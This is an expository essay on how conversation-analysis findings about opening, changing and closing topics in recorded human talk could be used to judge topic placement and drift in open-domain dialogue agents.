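# Using conversation analysis to judge topic appropriateness and drift in open-domain dialogue agents

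## What conversation analysis studies and what counts as a topic move

Conversation analysis is the study of recorded, naturally occurring talk, turn by turn, to find the practices that participants rely on. It began in American sociology in the 1960s, and its practitioners have long studied how people open, change and close topics. An open-domain dialogue agent is an AI system that can converse on any subject without a fixed task, such as a general chatbot or companion app. It must decide when to leave a subject, what to bring up next, and whether to bring up anything at all, which a ticket-booking system rarely has to do. It is an open question whether findings about human talk can separate the good choices from the bad ones.

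Suppose a user tells an agent that her mother goes into hospital tomorrow for an operation, and that she doesn't know what to say to her tonight. The agent replies that this sounds hard, then asks where she would like to travel this summer. Most people would find the question jarring. The problem seems to be where the question comes in the conversation, and perhaps also that no phrase like "on a different note" introduces it. The subject is harmless, and the sentence is grammatical and friendly. The same words would have passed without notice if the user had just said that her mother was longing for a holiday once she recovered. They might also have passed twenty minutes later, when the two had finished talking about the operation and were only saying "okay" and "yeah".

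That exchange is an invention, and the founders of conversation analysis would have objected to it on exactly those grounds.

### Recordings, turns and pairs

Harvey Sacks began lecturing on conversation at UCLA in 1964. *Conversation Analysis* (Goodwin and Heritage, 1990) traces the field to his collaboration with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. Sacks and Schegloff had studied under Erving Goffman, who treated face-to-face encounters as a subject in their own right, and they knew Harold Garfinkel, who investigated the everyday reasoning people use to make sense of one another. Sociologists and linguists at the time had little interest in real talk. The dominant sociology explained orderly conduct by people's internalised values, which gave sociologists little reason to examine the conduct closely. Noam Chomsky had persuaded many linguists that actual speech was too defective a sample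 of linguistic competence to be worth studying.

Sacks and his colleagues assumed the opposite: that talk is orderly in its details, and that the people talking make it orderly for each other. Their material was therefore tape. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), worked from audiotapes and transcripts of interactions that no researcher had set up by experiment or interview. Heritage, in a 2023 chapter also titled *Conversation Analysis*, gives Sacks's reasons. A scholar who makes up an example can only use what an audience will accept as reasonable, whereas a recording may contain things that nobody would have thought to make up. Other people can also go back to the recording and check. The approach spread slowly. Analysts had published fewer than twenty papers by the time Sacks died in 1975, though by 2020 the yearly output had grown about fortyfold. Some of the newer work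 concerns machines: Waring and Lee (2026), in *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence*, review a whole corpus of studies of people talking with AI systems, and Stokoe, Albert and Pearl (2026) bring the field's findings to commercial products in *What is "conversational" about conversational technologies, products, and services?*

The basic unit is the turn, the stretch of talk that one speaker produces before another takes over. Speakers build turns from smaller units, which in English may be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words, according to the encyclopedia entry *Turn-constructional unit (TCU)*. The speaker may change at the end of each unit. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, who developed the turn-taking model, wanted it to apply to any speakers and any topic while still adapting closely to each occasion.

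In conversation analysis, an adjacency pair is two consecutive turns by different speakers, where the first makes a particular kind of second expected. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. The pair matters to the method because the second turn is evidence of how its speaker understood the first.

Heritage describes a nurse's visit to the home of a new baby. The baby is chewing on something, and the nurse remarks, "He's enjoying that, isn't he." The father agrees that he certainly is. The mother answers that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. The father took the remark as something to agree with, while the mother took it as possible criticism of how she feeds her child. Analysts can see both interpretations in the parents' replies without guessing. Conversation analysts call this use of the next turn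 as evidence the next-turn proof procedure (Eilittä and Vatanen, 2025, *Adjacency pair*).

Participants can ask "why that now" about anything said in a conversation, and Schegloff and Sacks held that this question is relevant to utterances everywhere in conversation. The answer may even determine what kind of utterance something is. "At six o'clock", for example, is an answer only because it follows a question.

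Margaret Wetherell, in a debate with Schegloff, treated "why that now?" as a question analysts ask about a piece of talk. In *Reply to Wetherell* (1998), Schegloff objected that the question belongs first to the people talking, and that analysts study it only because participants are already working on it. He also stressed how much each word can cover. "That" may be a whole utterance, an intonation, or the choice of one name for a person over another. "Now" may be a point within a turn, a sequence, or the whole conversation. For a change of subject, "that" is the new subject and "now" is directly after whatever the other person has just said. The user with the sick mother can find only unflattering answers to why travel should come up at that moment, for instance that the agent's reply is a way of getting off the subject of her mother.

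### How analysts show that a norm exists

Goodwin and Heritage describe the adjacency pair, such as a question and its answer, as a procedure by which people hold one another accountable. They reject the reading that answering is the norm simply because people usually answer questions. On their account, the best evidence for the procedure comes from occasions when the expected turn does not arrive.

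Eilittä and Vatanen reproduce a recording in which a small boy calls his father, who is listening to a friend. The boy says "daddy" twice without getting a reply, touches his father's neck, and says it a third time before his father replies "what". By repeating the call, the boy treats the reply as missing. He would have no reason to do this if a reply merely tended to follow a call. People who cannot supply an expected reply also show that it was expected. In a case that Turowetz (2023), in *Conditional relevance*, takes from Heritage's earlier work, one speaker asks whether the train goes on the boat, and the other has no idea and adds that "she hasn't said". The second speaker is giving a reason for not answering, and people do not usually give reasons for failing to do what nobody expected of them.

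A third, subtler repair comes from Schegloff and Sacks. A woman tells of a man who phoned some professors to arrange a visit. They had agreed to book and pay for his room, but when he asked them to book one for his parents too, there was a deep silence at the other end. He then said, "Oh well they'll pay for their own". He took the silence to be the professors' and a sign of trouble, so he changed his request to one they could respond to. The transcript records the woman's story and not the call itself, so it is weak evidence of what happened on the call. It is better evidence that she, and presumably her listener, found a silence in that position worth reporting and knew what it meant.

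Schegloff's *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968) shows how to handle a case that breaks a proposed rule. He began with the rule that the person who picks up the telephone speaks first, which fitted 499 of his 500 calls. In the remaining call, the person picked up and said nothing, and the caller spoke. Schegloff replaced the rule with one in which the ringing phone is a summons and the first "hello" answers it. The new rule also covers the 500th call, because the caller received no answer to the ring and summoned again by voice, much as the boy did with his father. In *Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction* (1987), Schegloff wrote that the puzzle had been how the two people in that call had also managed to get a conversation going. Analysts have treated exceptions this way ever since the 1968 study. An exception counts against a proposed norm if the participants carry on as though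 nothing had happened, and in its favour if they visibly deal with it.

Speakers are under much less pressure to respond to remarks and announcements than to questions. Eilittä and Vatanen include a recording of people shovelling dung in a sheep stable, and one of them remarks that the job seems bottomless. Nobody replies for more than half a minute, and the silence causes no trouble. Since many topics begin with a remark, silence after one does not by itself show that the topic was a bad choice.

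Participants may also deal with a departure by drawing conclusions about the person responsible. Heritage lists inattention, rudeness and hostility among the things people infer from a missing answer. Schegloff and Sacks say that someone who says goodbye without leaving the other person room to reply comes across as angry or brusque. In a footnote, they extend this to topics and say that a speaker who shuts a topic down at the wrong place may seem to be "avoiding the issue". This is close to what is wrong with the question about summer travel, but they cite no recording to support it and say that it needs an analysis of topic that they cannot develop in the paper. They call their whole account preliminary and add that not enough is known about how a topic is organised. A good deal of evidence supports the general method, but applying it to topics required later work.

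Even when nothing fails in a conversation, there is evidence that speakers have a sense of where things belong. Two strangers on a plane may talk for an hour before one of them says, "By the way, my name is ...". Introductions belong near the start, and "by the way" shows that the speaker knows this one is late. Schegloff and Sacks call such phrases misplacement markers.

### What a topic move is

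A topic move is a turn, or part of one, that opens, changes, resumes or closes a topic. The word "topic" is itself hard to define. Olguín (2026), in *Topic*, explains that conversation analysts treat a topic more as something the participants produce together, when one offers a matter for discussion and the other goes along, than as a theme that a reader could extract from the transcript. Olguín illustrates this with a four-line exchange from one of Sacks's lectures. A caller says that he has a fourteen-year-old son and is told that this is all right. He then says that he also has a dog, and the reply is "Oh, I'm sorry."

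Nobody in the exchange changes the subject when the caller goes from his teenage son to his dog. He is trying to rent an apartment, and both are possible reasons for a landlord to turn him down. Küttner (2020), in *Tying sequences together*, states the general position that analysts look for coherence first in what successive turns do and how those actions relate, and only secondarily in what the turns are about. Any measure that compares the words of consecutive turns will have difficulty detecting the connection between the son and the dog.

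The same distinction helps with the word "inappropriate", which has two senses that people in AI development easily confuse. A subject may be unsuitable in itself, for example because it is offensive or dangerous, or a speaker may raise an acceptable subject at the wrong place or in the wrong way. Research on conversation covers both senses. Olguín notes that Sacks discussed how people treat some topics as "dangerous" and others as "safe", and that later researchers have studied how speakers approach delicate matters such as drug use. Jefferson used the phrase "inappropriately next-positioned matters" in the title of a 1984 chapter on how people move away from talk about troubles. In that phrase, whether a subject is appropriate depends on what it follows.

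Whether a subject is suitable in general does not determine whether it fits a particular point in a conversation. Overdose is a grave subject, but asking about it may be exactly right when someone has just described taking too many tablets. Summer travel is harmless, but it was the wrong thing to ask the woman with the sick mother about. A content filter that reads one message at a time may catch an unsuitable subject, but it cannot catch a misplaced one, because a subject is misplaced only in relation to the turns before it. Conversation analysis has most to offer on misplaced subjects, which are the focus from here on.

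### Topic drift

Topic drift is movement away from an earlier topic over several turns. The name sounds like a defect, and AI research usually treats drift as a difficulty that a system has to withstand. *PrivDrift* (2026), a test of whether models leak a user's secrets, creates "topic drift" by inserting unrelated turns, dense with new names and tasks, between the secret and the final probe. People rarely talk like that, and the inserted turns are closer to a series of abrupt topic changes than to drift.

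Other kinds of drift in the AI literature have little to do with topic. *Drift No More?* (2025) studies "context drift", in which a model's output diverges from its goal over successive turns. In its experiments, the divergence levelled off, and reminding the model of the goal reduced it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks "persona drift", a shift in a model's internal activity away from its usual assistant character. The shift was slight in conversations about coding and writing but large in therapy-like or philosophical ones. A model's persona could therefore drift a long way while a user spends fifteen turns discussing the same grief, even though the topic never changes.

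Topic drift is ordinary in human talk. Sacks observed that topics generally flow into one another by linked steps, with no marked boundary, and Olguín presents this stepwise movement as a general feature of everyday conversation. Two friends who start by discussing a car repair and end up discussing somebody's divorce usually wouldn't think to explain the change. Distance from the starting point is therefore not a sign of a fault. A particular step might be a fault if it has no connection to the talk before it, comes when the other person has not finished, and is made with no sign that the speaker is aware of this.

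Users of AI systems also change topic abruptly. The University of Georgia's *Why ChatGPT still can't hold a conversation* reports that in the ChatGPT conversations a researcher named Lai analysed, people sometimes followed up on earlier exchanges and at other times issued new commands unrelated to the last reply. Someone who issues unrelated commands is treating the agent as a tool and may not care whether it raises topics at the right point in a conversation.

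### Three yardsticks

There are at least three ways to judge an agent's topic move. Criteria from conversation analysis would cover placement (where the move comes), fit (how it connects to the last turn), marking (whether the speaker acknowledges a jump), uptake (whether the other person takes up the topic) and closing (how the topic or the conversation ends). Developers compare systems using evaluation metrics, which score replies or whole dialogues for qualities such as relevance and coherence. Engagement metrics measure how much or how long people use a system, and they matter commercially where a company earns more from longer use.

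The three need not agree on the question about summer travel. The question fails on placement, fit and marking, but a metric that checks each reply for fluency and friendliness could pass it. If the user, caught off guard or just being polite, answers "Portugal, maybe" and stays for another ten minutes, an engagement metric will count that as a success.

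## How people open and change topics in recorded conversation

People usually come to a conversation with more than one thing to say. Schegloff and Sacks call these mentionables. They noticed that people may treat the first one raised as the reason for the whole conversation and report it that way afterwards, as in "he called to tell me that...". People may also conclude that it matters a good deal to the person who raised it.

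A topic doesn't get this status just by coming early. If someone answers "how are you" with a few words about a cold, nobody takes the cold to be what the call is about. A speaker can also use a preface like "Before I come to what I called about" to keep an early remark from counting. A student who starts a conversation in an instructor's office with "Two things" is telling the instructor to expect a second topic.

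People with news sometimes prefer not to open with it. In an example from Schegloff and Sacks, one person asks what's up, the other says "Not much" and returns the question, and the first answers "Nothing". Exchanges like this occur even in conversations where someone later brings up news. "Not much" is therefore weak evidence that a person has nothing to say, whether a friend or a chatbot asked.

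### Holding a matter back until it fits

A speaker who doesn't want to lead with a topic can wait until someone else says something it can follow from. Schegloff and Sacks call this fitting, and they think people prefer to bring things up this way. In one of their recordings, Ken, Roger and Al have been talking for 56 minutes when they fall silent for fifteen seconds. Ken then reminds the others of their unfinished discussion about why people race cars on the street. Roger says, "Oh, I was in a bad accident last night," and tells them that his legs are all cut up. He adds that he is "picking up the subject" of street racing.

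Roger had apparently gone nearly an hour without mentioning the accident. When he brought it up, he pointed out the connection to what Ken had said. We can't tell from the tape whether he had been waiting for an opening or only thought of it when Ken spoke.

Seventeen minutes later, Roger remarks that Al now likes to drive fast Austin Healeys. Al replies, "Not any more," and explains that the engine has blown up and needs $350 worth of work. Roger had sold him the car. Al's news is a correction because it follows Roger's remark, but it might well have sounded like a complaint about the sale if Al had opened the conversation with it.

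Fitting a topic to the other person's remark also gives the speaker a reason for raising it at that point ("why that now"). But a suitable remark may never come. Engineering students at Columbia once arranged a meeting with their dean to air their complaints but raised none of them. One student told a reporter, "The conversation never got around to that." News can also go stale while the speaker waits. In another of the extracts, a speaker has seen a friend filling in a form and has to ask what it means. The friend apologises for not having mentioned it, and the speaker replies, "you never tell me anything".

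Yang (2019) studied telephone calls between relatives, friends and neighbours in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*. The study describes how speakers sometimes create an opportunity to raise a topic, for instance by first steering the talk to something relevant to it.

### Steps and jumps

According to Yang, Sacks thought that people prefer stepwise movement to other ways of changing topic. *On the local sensitivity of conversation* (Bergmann, 1990) describes a family dinner where the topic moves a long way in a few turns. Uschi remarks that the food is quite garlicky and, a little later, that the carrots are delicious. She says she eats so many carrots that she should have very good eyes by now, which leads her to mention her prescription for new glasses. Somebody else then tells a story about Karin, who couldn't get her old frames any more and whose optician suggested respraying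 them.

Garlic is unrelated to spraying a pair of glasses, but nobody at the table announces a new topic or seems to need one announced. Some of the remarks follow silences of five or six seconds, so a pause alone does not make a gradual change of topic abrupt.

A disjunctive topic change has no such link to the talk before it. *Topic Nomination and Topic Pursuit* (Button and Casey, 1985) includes a telephone call in which Geri agrees to come over to Shirley's later for coffee. After they exchange an "okay", an "alright?" and an "mm hm", Shirley asks whether Geri has talked to Dana this week, which doesn't follow from the plan for coffee.

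Most of the detailed findings concern jumps, though Sacks thought them less usual than stepwise changes. This is partly because jumps are easier to find. Talk visibly winds down before a jump and starts up again after it, as Yang points out, whereas a stepwise change leaves no clear boundary. Schegloff, in *The organization of sequences as a source of coherence in talk-in-interaction*, adds that gradual movement can make the topic of a stretch of talk unclear.

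Button and Casey identify three places where disjunctive changes are common: just after the opening of a conversation, after participants have shut down a topic, and once somebody has begun to end the conversation. Shirley asks about Dana when the arrangement for coffee is complete. Participants show that a topic is finished in various ways. For example, Paul Drew and Elizabeth Holt found that expressions such as "had a good innings" regularly come in the turn that sums up a topic and so begins to close it.

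In all three places, the conversation could go more than one way. Near the beginning, the caller may not yet have given the reason for the call. After a topic has ended, the participants might say goodbye. Someone who starts a new topic at any of these points is also proposing what the participants should do next. Button and Casey think this is why people begin these topics jointly, over several turns.

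In the invented exchange about the hospital, the agent's question about summer travel came in none of these places. The agent should not be blamed, though, for putting sympathy and a new question into one turn. *The use of interlocking multi-unit turns in topic shifts* describes how speakers in English telephone calls shift or resume a topic with turns made of several linked units.

### Devices for starting a topic

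In his 2007 book on sequences, Schegloff uses "topic proffer" for a turn that offers a topic for the other person to take up or decline. Olguín explains that the other person is expected to do one or the other next, much as a question calls for an answer. Button and Casey had already described three more specific devices, which differ in how much they specify and in whose news they concern.

A topic initial elicitor, such as "What's new?", asks for news without naming any. Button and Casey first described it in a 1984 chapter. In one of their calls, Nancy and Hyla have just settled that Hyla will come at about eight. Nancy then asks whether Hyla has "anything else to report." After some hesitation, Hyla says that she is getting her hair cut tomorrow, and Nancy answers "Oh really?" The question was open enough that even minor news was a suitable answer. Button and Casey think elicitors suit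 moments when a conversation may be ending, because using one shows that the speaker is willing to keep talking about any subject.

Callers also use elicitors near the beginning of a call. In one call, Dave asks Pete what's going on and doesn't say until eleven turns later that he wants to talk about what Pete is doing next week. Because Dave asks for Pete's news first, his own business is no longer the only reason for the call.

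An itemised news enquiry names something in the other person's life and invites news about it. Button and Casey distinguish it from an ordinary request for information, such as when a caller to Hillcrest High School asks whether the school is open. The caller learns that it is, mentions that the bus is late, says thank you and hangs up. Neither speaker makes the late bus a topic, though it could have become one. When Jenny asks Ida when she is getting her dining room suite, Ida says "Well not yet" and adds that they called last week. "Not yet" would have answered the question, but by adding to it Ida treats the question as an invitation to tell her news, and Jenny can now ask what happened when they called.

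Some of these enquiries ask for progress on a matter already under way, like the dining room suite. Others concern a trouble the speaker knows about. "How's your foot?" Clara asks, and Agnes reports that it is healing beautifully. Speakers can also ask about an activity that may have produced news. Agnes asks Portia about the restaurant where Portia works and hears that last night was as busy as summer. In every case the speaker must already know something about the other person's life. If the agent in the hospital example kept a record of the conversation, it could ask the next day how the operation had gone.

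A news announcement reports something the speaker knows first-hand. Shirley tells Geri, "Your mother met Michael last night," without saying where they met or what happened. She has picked people Geri knows and said only enough to let Geri show interest. Geri's reply, "Oh really?", adds no news but invites Shirley to say more. A chatbot has few honest uses for news announcements because it rarely has first-hand news.

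### Flat replies and what follows them

The other person may take up the topic at once, as Ida does, or may give a reply that could end it, which Button and Casey call a curtailing move. The speaker who offered the topic can then pursue it or let it drop, and the choice seems to depend on the kind of offer and how the other person turned it down.

Two replies to an elicitor can both report no news and still have different consequences. When Maggie asks Lawrence what he has been up to, he says it has been about the same, which gives a reason for having nothing to tell. Maggie helps him by asking whether he is still in the real estate business, and he begins a long story about an associate's nervous breakdown. But when Hyla answers "What's doing" with only "nothing", Nancy replies, "You didn't go meet Grahame?" The question sounds like an accusation, implying that Hyla had something to report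 and was keeping it back. Hyla then starts to tell the story.

Button and Casey suggest that people tend to hear a bare "nothing" as holding something back. In one call, Pete says "nothing doing" and Marvin repeats the phrase back to him. Pete later turns out to have been out of work since the eighth of October. Button and Casey have only a handful of such cases, but the difference between a bare reply and an explained one is easy to see in each.

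A person announcing news may reply flatly when given a chance to say more. One caller says, "Oh I got hurt a little bit last night." The other person says "You did," which leaves room for the story, but the caller answers only "Yeah". When asked what happened, the caller describes an injury to a little finger that meant about three and a half hours in surgery. Just before this exchange, the caller had offered to end the conversation. The caller could find out whether the other person had time for the story by waiting to be asked for it.

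Speakers may also want to be asked for delicate news. Jenny tells Ann that she went round to see Ida's new furniture. She waits for Ann to ask whether it looks nice, praises it, and then says that the cabinet is too big for where it is. If she had started with the cabinet, she would have been volunteering criticism of a mutual friend. Olguín found much the same sequence in a Spanish call. A daughter tells her mother that "Daddy" has found her baby, Macarena, completely changed. The mother says "Oh really?", but the daughter only confirms it, so the mother has to ask what he said. The daughter answers that he said the baby was getting prettier every time.

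These cases make uptake harder to use as a test. A one-word reply may come from someone who wants the topic dropped or from someone who hopes for another question. An agent that abandoned a subject after any short answer would never have heard about the surgery. Elsewhere, a short answer does close the subject. Nancy asks Hyla whether she got the mail today, with a particular letter in mind, and Hyla says only that she did. Nancy says, "Sorry I brought it up," and Hyla answers, "Yeah." Nancy's apology is good evidence that she took the topic to be unwelcome.

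When someone answers a question about a trouble with "fine", the person who asked may offer some of the news instead. One caller asks, "How's Tina doing," is told that she is doing well, and replies, "Is she? I heard she got divorced." After a little more pressing, the caller learns that Tina is about to remarry. The same approach fails in two other calls. In one, Jane asks Ilene how she is feeling and whether she had a good sleep, and remarks that she isn't white any more, but Ilene says only that she is fine. In the other, a caller who has heard that Marge was unwell a few weeks ago gets only confirmation that everything is all right now. Both conversations end soon afterwards.

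An enthusiastic response to a topic does not show that it was raised at the right place. Lawrence tells Maggie that he is calling to see whether they can meet and have some fun again. She laughs, says "Sounds delightful" and asks how his sister and her husband are. Button and Casey read this as a shift away from the invitation. Lawrence answers at length about his sister's bad cold and her husband's gall bladder operation. A score based on the length of his answer would rate Maggie's question highly, even though the question leaves Lawrence without a date.

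### When a topic runs down

Topic attrition occurs when people stop developing a topic and it gradually ends. Jefferson, as summarised by Olguín, noticed that both people may pass up the chance to say more, with replies such as "yeah" and "mm hm". Silences also become longer or more frequent. A new topic can then restart the stalled conversation, and whoever introduces it is unlikely to be cutting anyone off.

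Douglas Maynard (1980) found that topic changes recur after failed speaker transitions, when one person stops and nobody else takes a turn. They also occurred after disagreements and when a listener was not paying attention. A disagreement does not mean that a topic has run out, since people may change the subject because they still have plenty to say about it. People may therefore recognise a sudden topic change after an argument as something speakers do, even if they do not welcome it.

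Participants also do not have to find a new subject after attrition. Olguín notes that they sometimes revive the old one after a lapse. When Ken broke the fifteen-second silence, he returned to a discussion from before Easter. An agent that introduced a new topic whenever replies became short would leave users little room to return to their own.

### Getting away from talk about a trouble

Illness, bereavement and other troubles are hard subjects to leave. Sacks called troubles a "rich" topic, one that generates a great deal of further talk, so speakers cannot count on the subject running out. Gail Jefferson wrote a 1984 chapter on this problem, *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*. The title refers to matters that would be out of place right after a trouble but that speakers can reach gradually.

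In a gradual exit, each turn still connects to the one before, but the focus moves to something close to the trouble and then to something further off. Lawrence's exchange with Maggie may contain the first steps. He tells her that his sister's husband, Charlie, had a serious operation and that at his age it may be a little rough. Maggie says, "No more wild game hunting, huh?" Lawrence agrees, and she says how awful that must be for a man who has been so active. They are still talking about Charlie's illness, but hunting has come up, so either of them could now mention a trip or a place they both know without seeming to brush the operation aside. Button and Casey present the exchange as an example of topic development, so reading it as a possible exit goes beyond their analysis.

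Changing the subject abruptly can make the speaker suspect that the listener wants to drop it, as the question about summer travel did. In a stepwise change, each new remark follows more naturally from the conversation so far. For example, the agent could have asked how long the user's mother would be in hospital, and then what she was looking forward to once she was home.

The timing of a topic change within the telling probably matters too. Jefferson (1988), in *On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation*, describes recurring elements, each with its own position, that form what she calls a "candidate" sequence for telling a trouble. If tellings do follow such an order, a listener who starts to move away from the trouble while the teller is still setting it out does so too early, even if the transition is smooth. The user whose mother was in hospital had said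 two things about her trouble when the agent changed the subject.

A listener who wants to avoid a painful subject can move away from it in small, well-connected steps, and the speaker may not notice until the subject has changed. If evaluators credit an agent merely for connecting each turn to the last, they could reward it for steering people away from their troubles.

### Topics from the room

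Some topics come from people's immediate surroundings rather than from what they have said or planned to say. Bergmann calls this tendency local sensitivity. In one of his recordings, a man finishes explaining how some clothing makers dodged import duties. Less than a second later, his sister says, "Look how the cat is sleeping." Their mother agrees that she has never seen the cat lie like that. Another family is discussing a football coach's drinking when Hugo, the budgerigar, flies in. They greet him and call him over, and soon they are discussing whether a bird that lives on grain can be a gourmet.

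Hugo's entrance need not force the subject on everyone, because people can ignore a great deal of what happens around them. A guest, for example, often has to ignore a dirty mark on someone's shirt. Speakers also take up things that have been in view all along. In one conversation, two people sit in silence for sixteen seconds before one compliments the other's shoes. They talk about shoe cleaner, hiking boots and a coat that needs finishing. After another silence of fourteen seconds, the same person says, "That's a really nice sweater."

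Bergmann thinks remarks like these are especially useful for restarting talk after a lull. A speaker would need a reason to go back to the old topic, but can mention a sweater or a plate of carrots simply because everyone can see it, and the talk can soon move on. Uschi's remark about the food led to Karin's glasses within a couple of minutes. These remarks work best among people who expect to stay together with long gaps in their talk, such as a family in a living room or passengers in a car. Strangers on a slow train also use them when they complain about the train.

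An agent that exchanges only text with its user has no shared physical surroundings to talk about. When the conversation flags, it can draw on earlier talk, what it has stored about the user, or general subjects like summer travel. Earlier talk and stored information can supply a reason for bringing something up, but general subjects usually can't, so an agent that relies on them has to be more careful about where in the conversation it introduces them.

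### What a few dozen extracts can establish

*Analyzing Single Episodes of Interaction* explains that conversation analysts usually gather fragments that show one phenomenon and its variants. Button and Casey print about thirty numbered extracts, which is enough to show that a practice exists and how it works, particularly when the participants react to it. One "Sorry I brought it up" is good evidence that speakers can treat a short answer as a refusal of a topic, but it doesn't show how often they do.

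Schegloff and Sacks argued that a single "hello" could represent many others because people use it in a standard way, but that findings about how conversations end need more examples because people reach the end from a wide range of starting points. Changes of topic seem more like endings in this respect. A speaker may be moving on from a joke, a quarrel or talk about an illness, and an extract showing one of these may not show how people move on from the others.

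It is also hard to judge whether the findings hold for other languages and groups. Schegloff and Sacks used only conversations in American English, but they declined to describe them as specifically American because nobody had shown that being American made any difference to how people talked. The Spanish call about the baby makes it less likely that news announcements are specific to English, but one call cannot show how common they are in Spanish or whether people in some other culture would find them rude.

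Sacks held that people usually change topic by stepwise movement. This is a claim about frequency, so selected extracts are not enough to test it. Designers also can't use them to decide how long a silence should last before an agent brings up something new, since the remark about the cat came after 0.8 seconds and the one about the sweater after 14 seconds.

Claims that something does not happen are even weaker. Button and Casey report that news announcements seemed to be absent once a conversation had begun to close. They say they were interested in the design of the devices, not the statistics, and they reason that an announcement pushes a topic too strongly at that point. Yet in their own collection, a caller with an injured finger announces the injury right after offering to let the other person go. They could reply that the closing had not properly begun, since the other person had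 not yet accepted the offer. Even so, an agent built to treat news at that point as a mistake would have faulted the caller, although the other person was willing to listen.

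## How people close topics and end conversations

The caller with the injured finger offered to let the other person go, but the call continued through an account of the surgery. Neither of them could have ended it just by falling silent. In ordinary turn-taking, another person may start to speak whenever the current speaker reaches a possible end. This applies after every turn, so the turn-taking system doesn't provide for a last one. Someone who stops talking is still in the conversation, and the other person will attribute the silence to them, perhaps taking it as a sign that they are angry or offended.

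To end a conversation, both people must arrive together at a point where one finishes speaking, the other doesn't start, and neither hears the silence as someone's failure to take a turn. Schegloff and Sacks call this the closing problem. Even friends who say goodbye easily have to solve it, so it is different from the difficulty of getting away from a talkative acquaintance.

### From the last topic to the last goodbye

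The final step is usually a terminal exchange, a pair of turns such as "bye" and "bye". Both turns are needed because the first only proposes ending the conversation now, and the second shows that the other person has understood and agrees. After that, no one is expected to speak next. Speakers also use "okay", "see you" or "thank you" this way. All of these have other uses, so the words alone don't show that a conversation is ending.

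People also can't say goodbye at any point in a conversation. When one person says it, the other is expected to return it in the next turn, which would shut out anyone who still had something to bring up. People often have something left to say because they hold matters back until they fit into the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks conclude that participants need some warning that the conversation is about to end, and much of their paper is about how people give it.

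One kind of warning that a conversation is about to end comes after a topic has ended, but a topic has no recognisable end when speakers move stepwise into the next one, which Schegloff and Sacks call "topic shading". Speakers who want to finish a topic can use an exchange like "Okay?" and "Alright". This exchange doesn't depend on the topic, though it seems to belong with certain kinds, such as arrangements, requests and complaints. In one recording, Johnson says they will see if they can tie in their plans a little better, and Baldwin answers "Okay, fine." Johnson asks "Alright?", Baldwin says "Right", and they say goodbye a moment later.

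People also finish a topic by offering a piece of conventional wisdom as its lesson. For example, Theresa tells Dorrinne, "Things always work out for the best." Dorrinne replies "Oh certainly" and then "Alright, Tess," and they say goodbye almost at once. Such sayings are hard to disagree with, and someone who agrees with one also accepts that the topic can end there.

An agent could seem to avoid an issue without changing the subject, by closing the topic at the wrong point. Suppose it had told the user whose mother was going into hospital that these things usually turn out fine. The reply would have been kind and on topic, but it would have suited the end of a conversation, and the user had only just begun this one. The reply would probably still pass a relevance metric.

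### "Okay" and "I've got to go"

Once a topic has ended, a speaker can say just "okay", "well" or "so" with falling intonation. Schegloff and Sacks call such a turn a possible pre-closing. The speaker passes, neither adding to the old topic nor starting a new one, so the other person can bring up something unrelated without seeming to ignore what came before. If the other person also passes, with an "okay" of their own, the two have begun to close the conversation.

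An "okay" is only a *possible* pre-closing because the other person may use the free turn to raise a new topic, which can lead to much more talk. In one conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20. Schegloff and Sacks don't see this as a problem for their account, since they think "okay" is useful partly because it gives the other person a chance to go on.

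With the pre-closing "I've got to go," a speaker announces a reason for ending the conversation, or what Schegloff and Sacks call a warrant. When two people exchange "okay"s, the warrant is that neither has taken the chance to continue. The speaker also doesn't have to wait for the end of a topic to say "I've got to go." Someone whose dinner is burning can interrupt a story, or even a sentence, to say so. The other person can still bring something up, but "I've got to go" doesn't invite a new topic as "okay" does.

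This difference matters for an agent deciding whether to introduce a topic. If a user has finished with a subject and writes "okay", a new topic is appropriate, though the agent may also pass. Schegloff and Sacks treat closing as what will happen next unless somebody raises a new topic. If the user writes "I've got to go", a new topic is uninvited, however interesting it may be. An agent that treats both messages as a lull will misunderstand the second.

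An "ok" can be hard to interpret in text, where it has no intonation, so the agent has to judge from its position in the conversation. Halfway through a set of instructions, it probably means that the user is ready for the next step.

Many of the reasons people give for ending a conversation refer to the other person's interests. A caller can say "I'll let you go, I don't want to tie up your phone", while the person who answered can say that the call must be costing the caller a lot of money. Speakers also use reasons they picked up earlier in the conversation. In one call, the person who answers says that Officer Henry is locked in a cage with a lion in the television series *Daktari*. Several minutes later, the caller offers to let them get back to the show. A routine question like "what are you doing?" can also supply a reason, since the answer may be an activity the person can return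 to. Such reasons are considerate, but they don't make clear which person wants to stop.

Where a remark comes in a conversation can also override its literal meaning. In one phone call, Jack wants to invite Judy somewhere but learns that she is going out to dinner. He tells her to get on her clothes, get out and collect some of that free food, and says they'll make it some other time. She says "Okay then, Jack," and they exchange goodbyes. Grammatically, she has accepted an order, but what she has agreed to is ending the call. Schegloff and Sacks point out that she wouldn't be breaking her word if she didn't get dressed.

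### Offers to close before a topic starts

People also offer to end conversations they have just begun. Questions such as "Did I wake you?", "Are you busy?" and "Am I taking you away from your dinner?" come at or near the beginning of a topic, often the first one. They reverse the expectation set by "okay", so the talk will go ahead unless the other person gives a reason to stop. Vera, for example, says she hasn't even started to get dinner, so her caller can carry on.

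In one case the offer comes in the middle of a painful story. The speaker is describing how, about two weeks before a woman died, she found herself driving over to see her alone. There are pauses of more than a second, and the listener says only "yeah". The speaker says it took half an hour to park, then asks, "Are you busy?" The listener says no, but adds that her little granddaughter is there. The speaker takes this to mean that it is hard for the listener to listen, tells her to enjoy her granddaughter, and suggests meeting on Thursday.

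Schegloff and Sacks use the call to show that an accepted offer leads to a closing, usually with arrangements to talk again. The call is also relevant to uptake. The listener never asked to stop, and even said that she would be taking the child home soon. But she had given the speaker very little encouragement, which may be why the speaker asked her question.

An offer of this kind is easy to accept because the topic hasn't properly started. Schegloff and Sacks note that somebody who declines it may not soon get another chance to leave without interrupting. An agent could therefore ask whether the user has time before it raises a long or difficult subject, though this only helps if the agent drops the subject when the user says "not really".

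### When one person closes too soon

People make some phone calls for a single purpose, and the natural place to end such a call is when that topic ends. Schegloff and Sacks suggest that if the person who answered tries to end the call and the caller doesn't go along, the caller may not be satisfied that the matter is settled.

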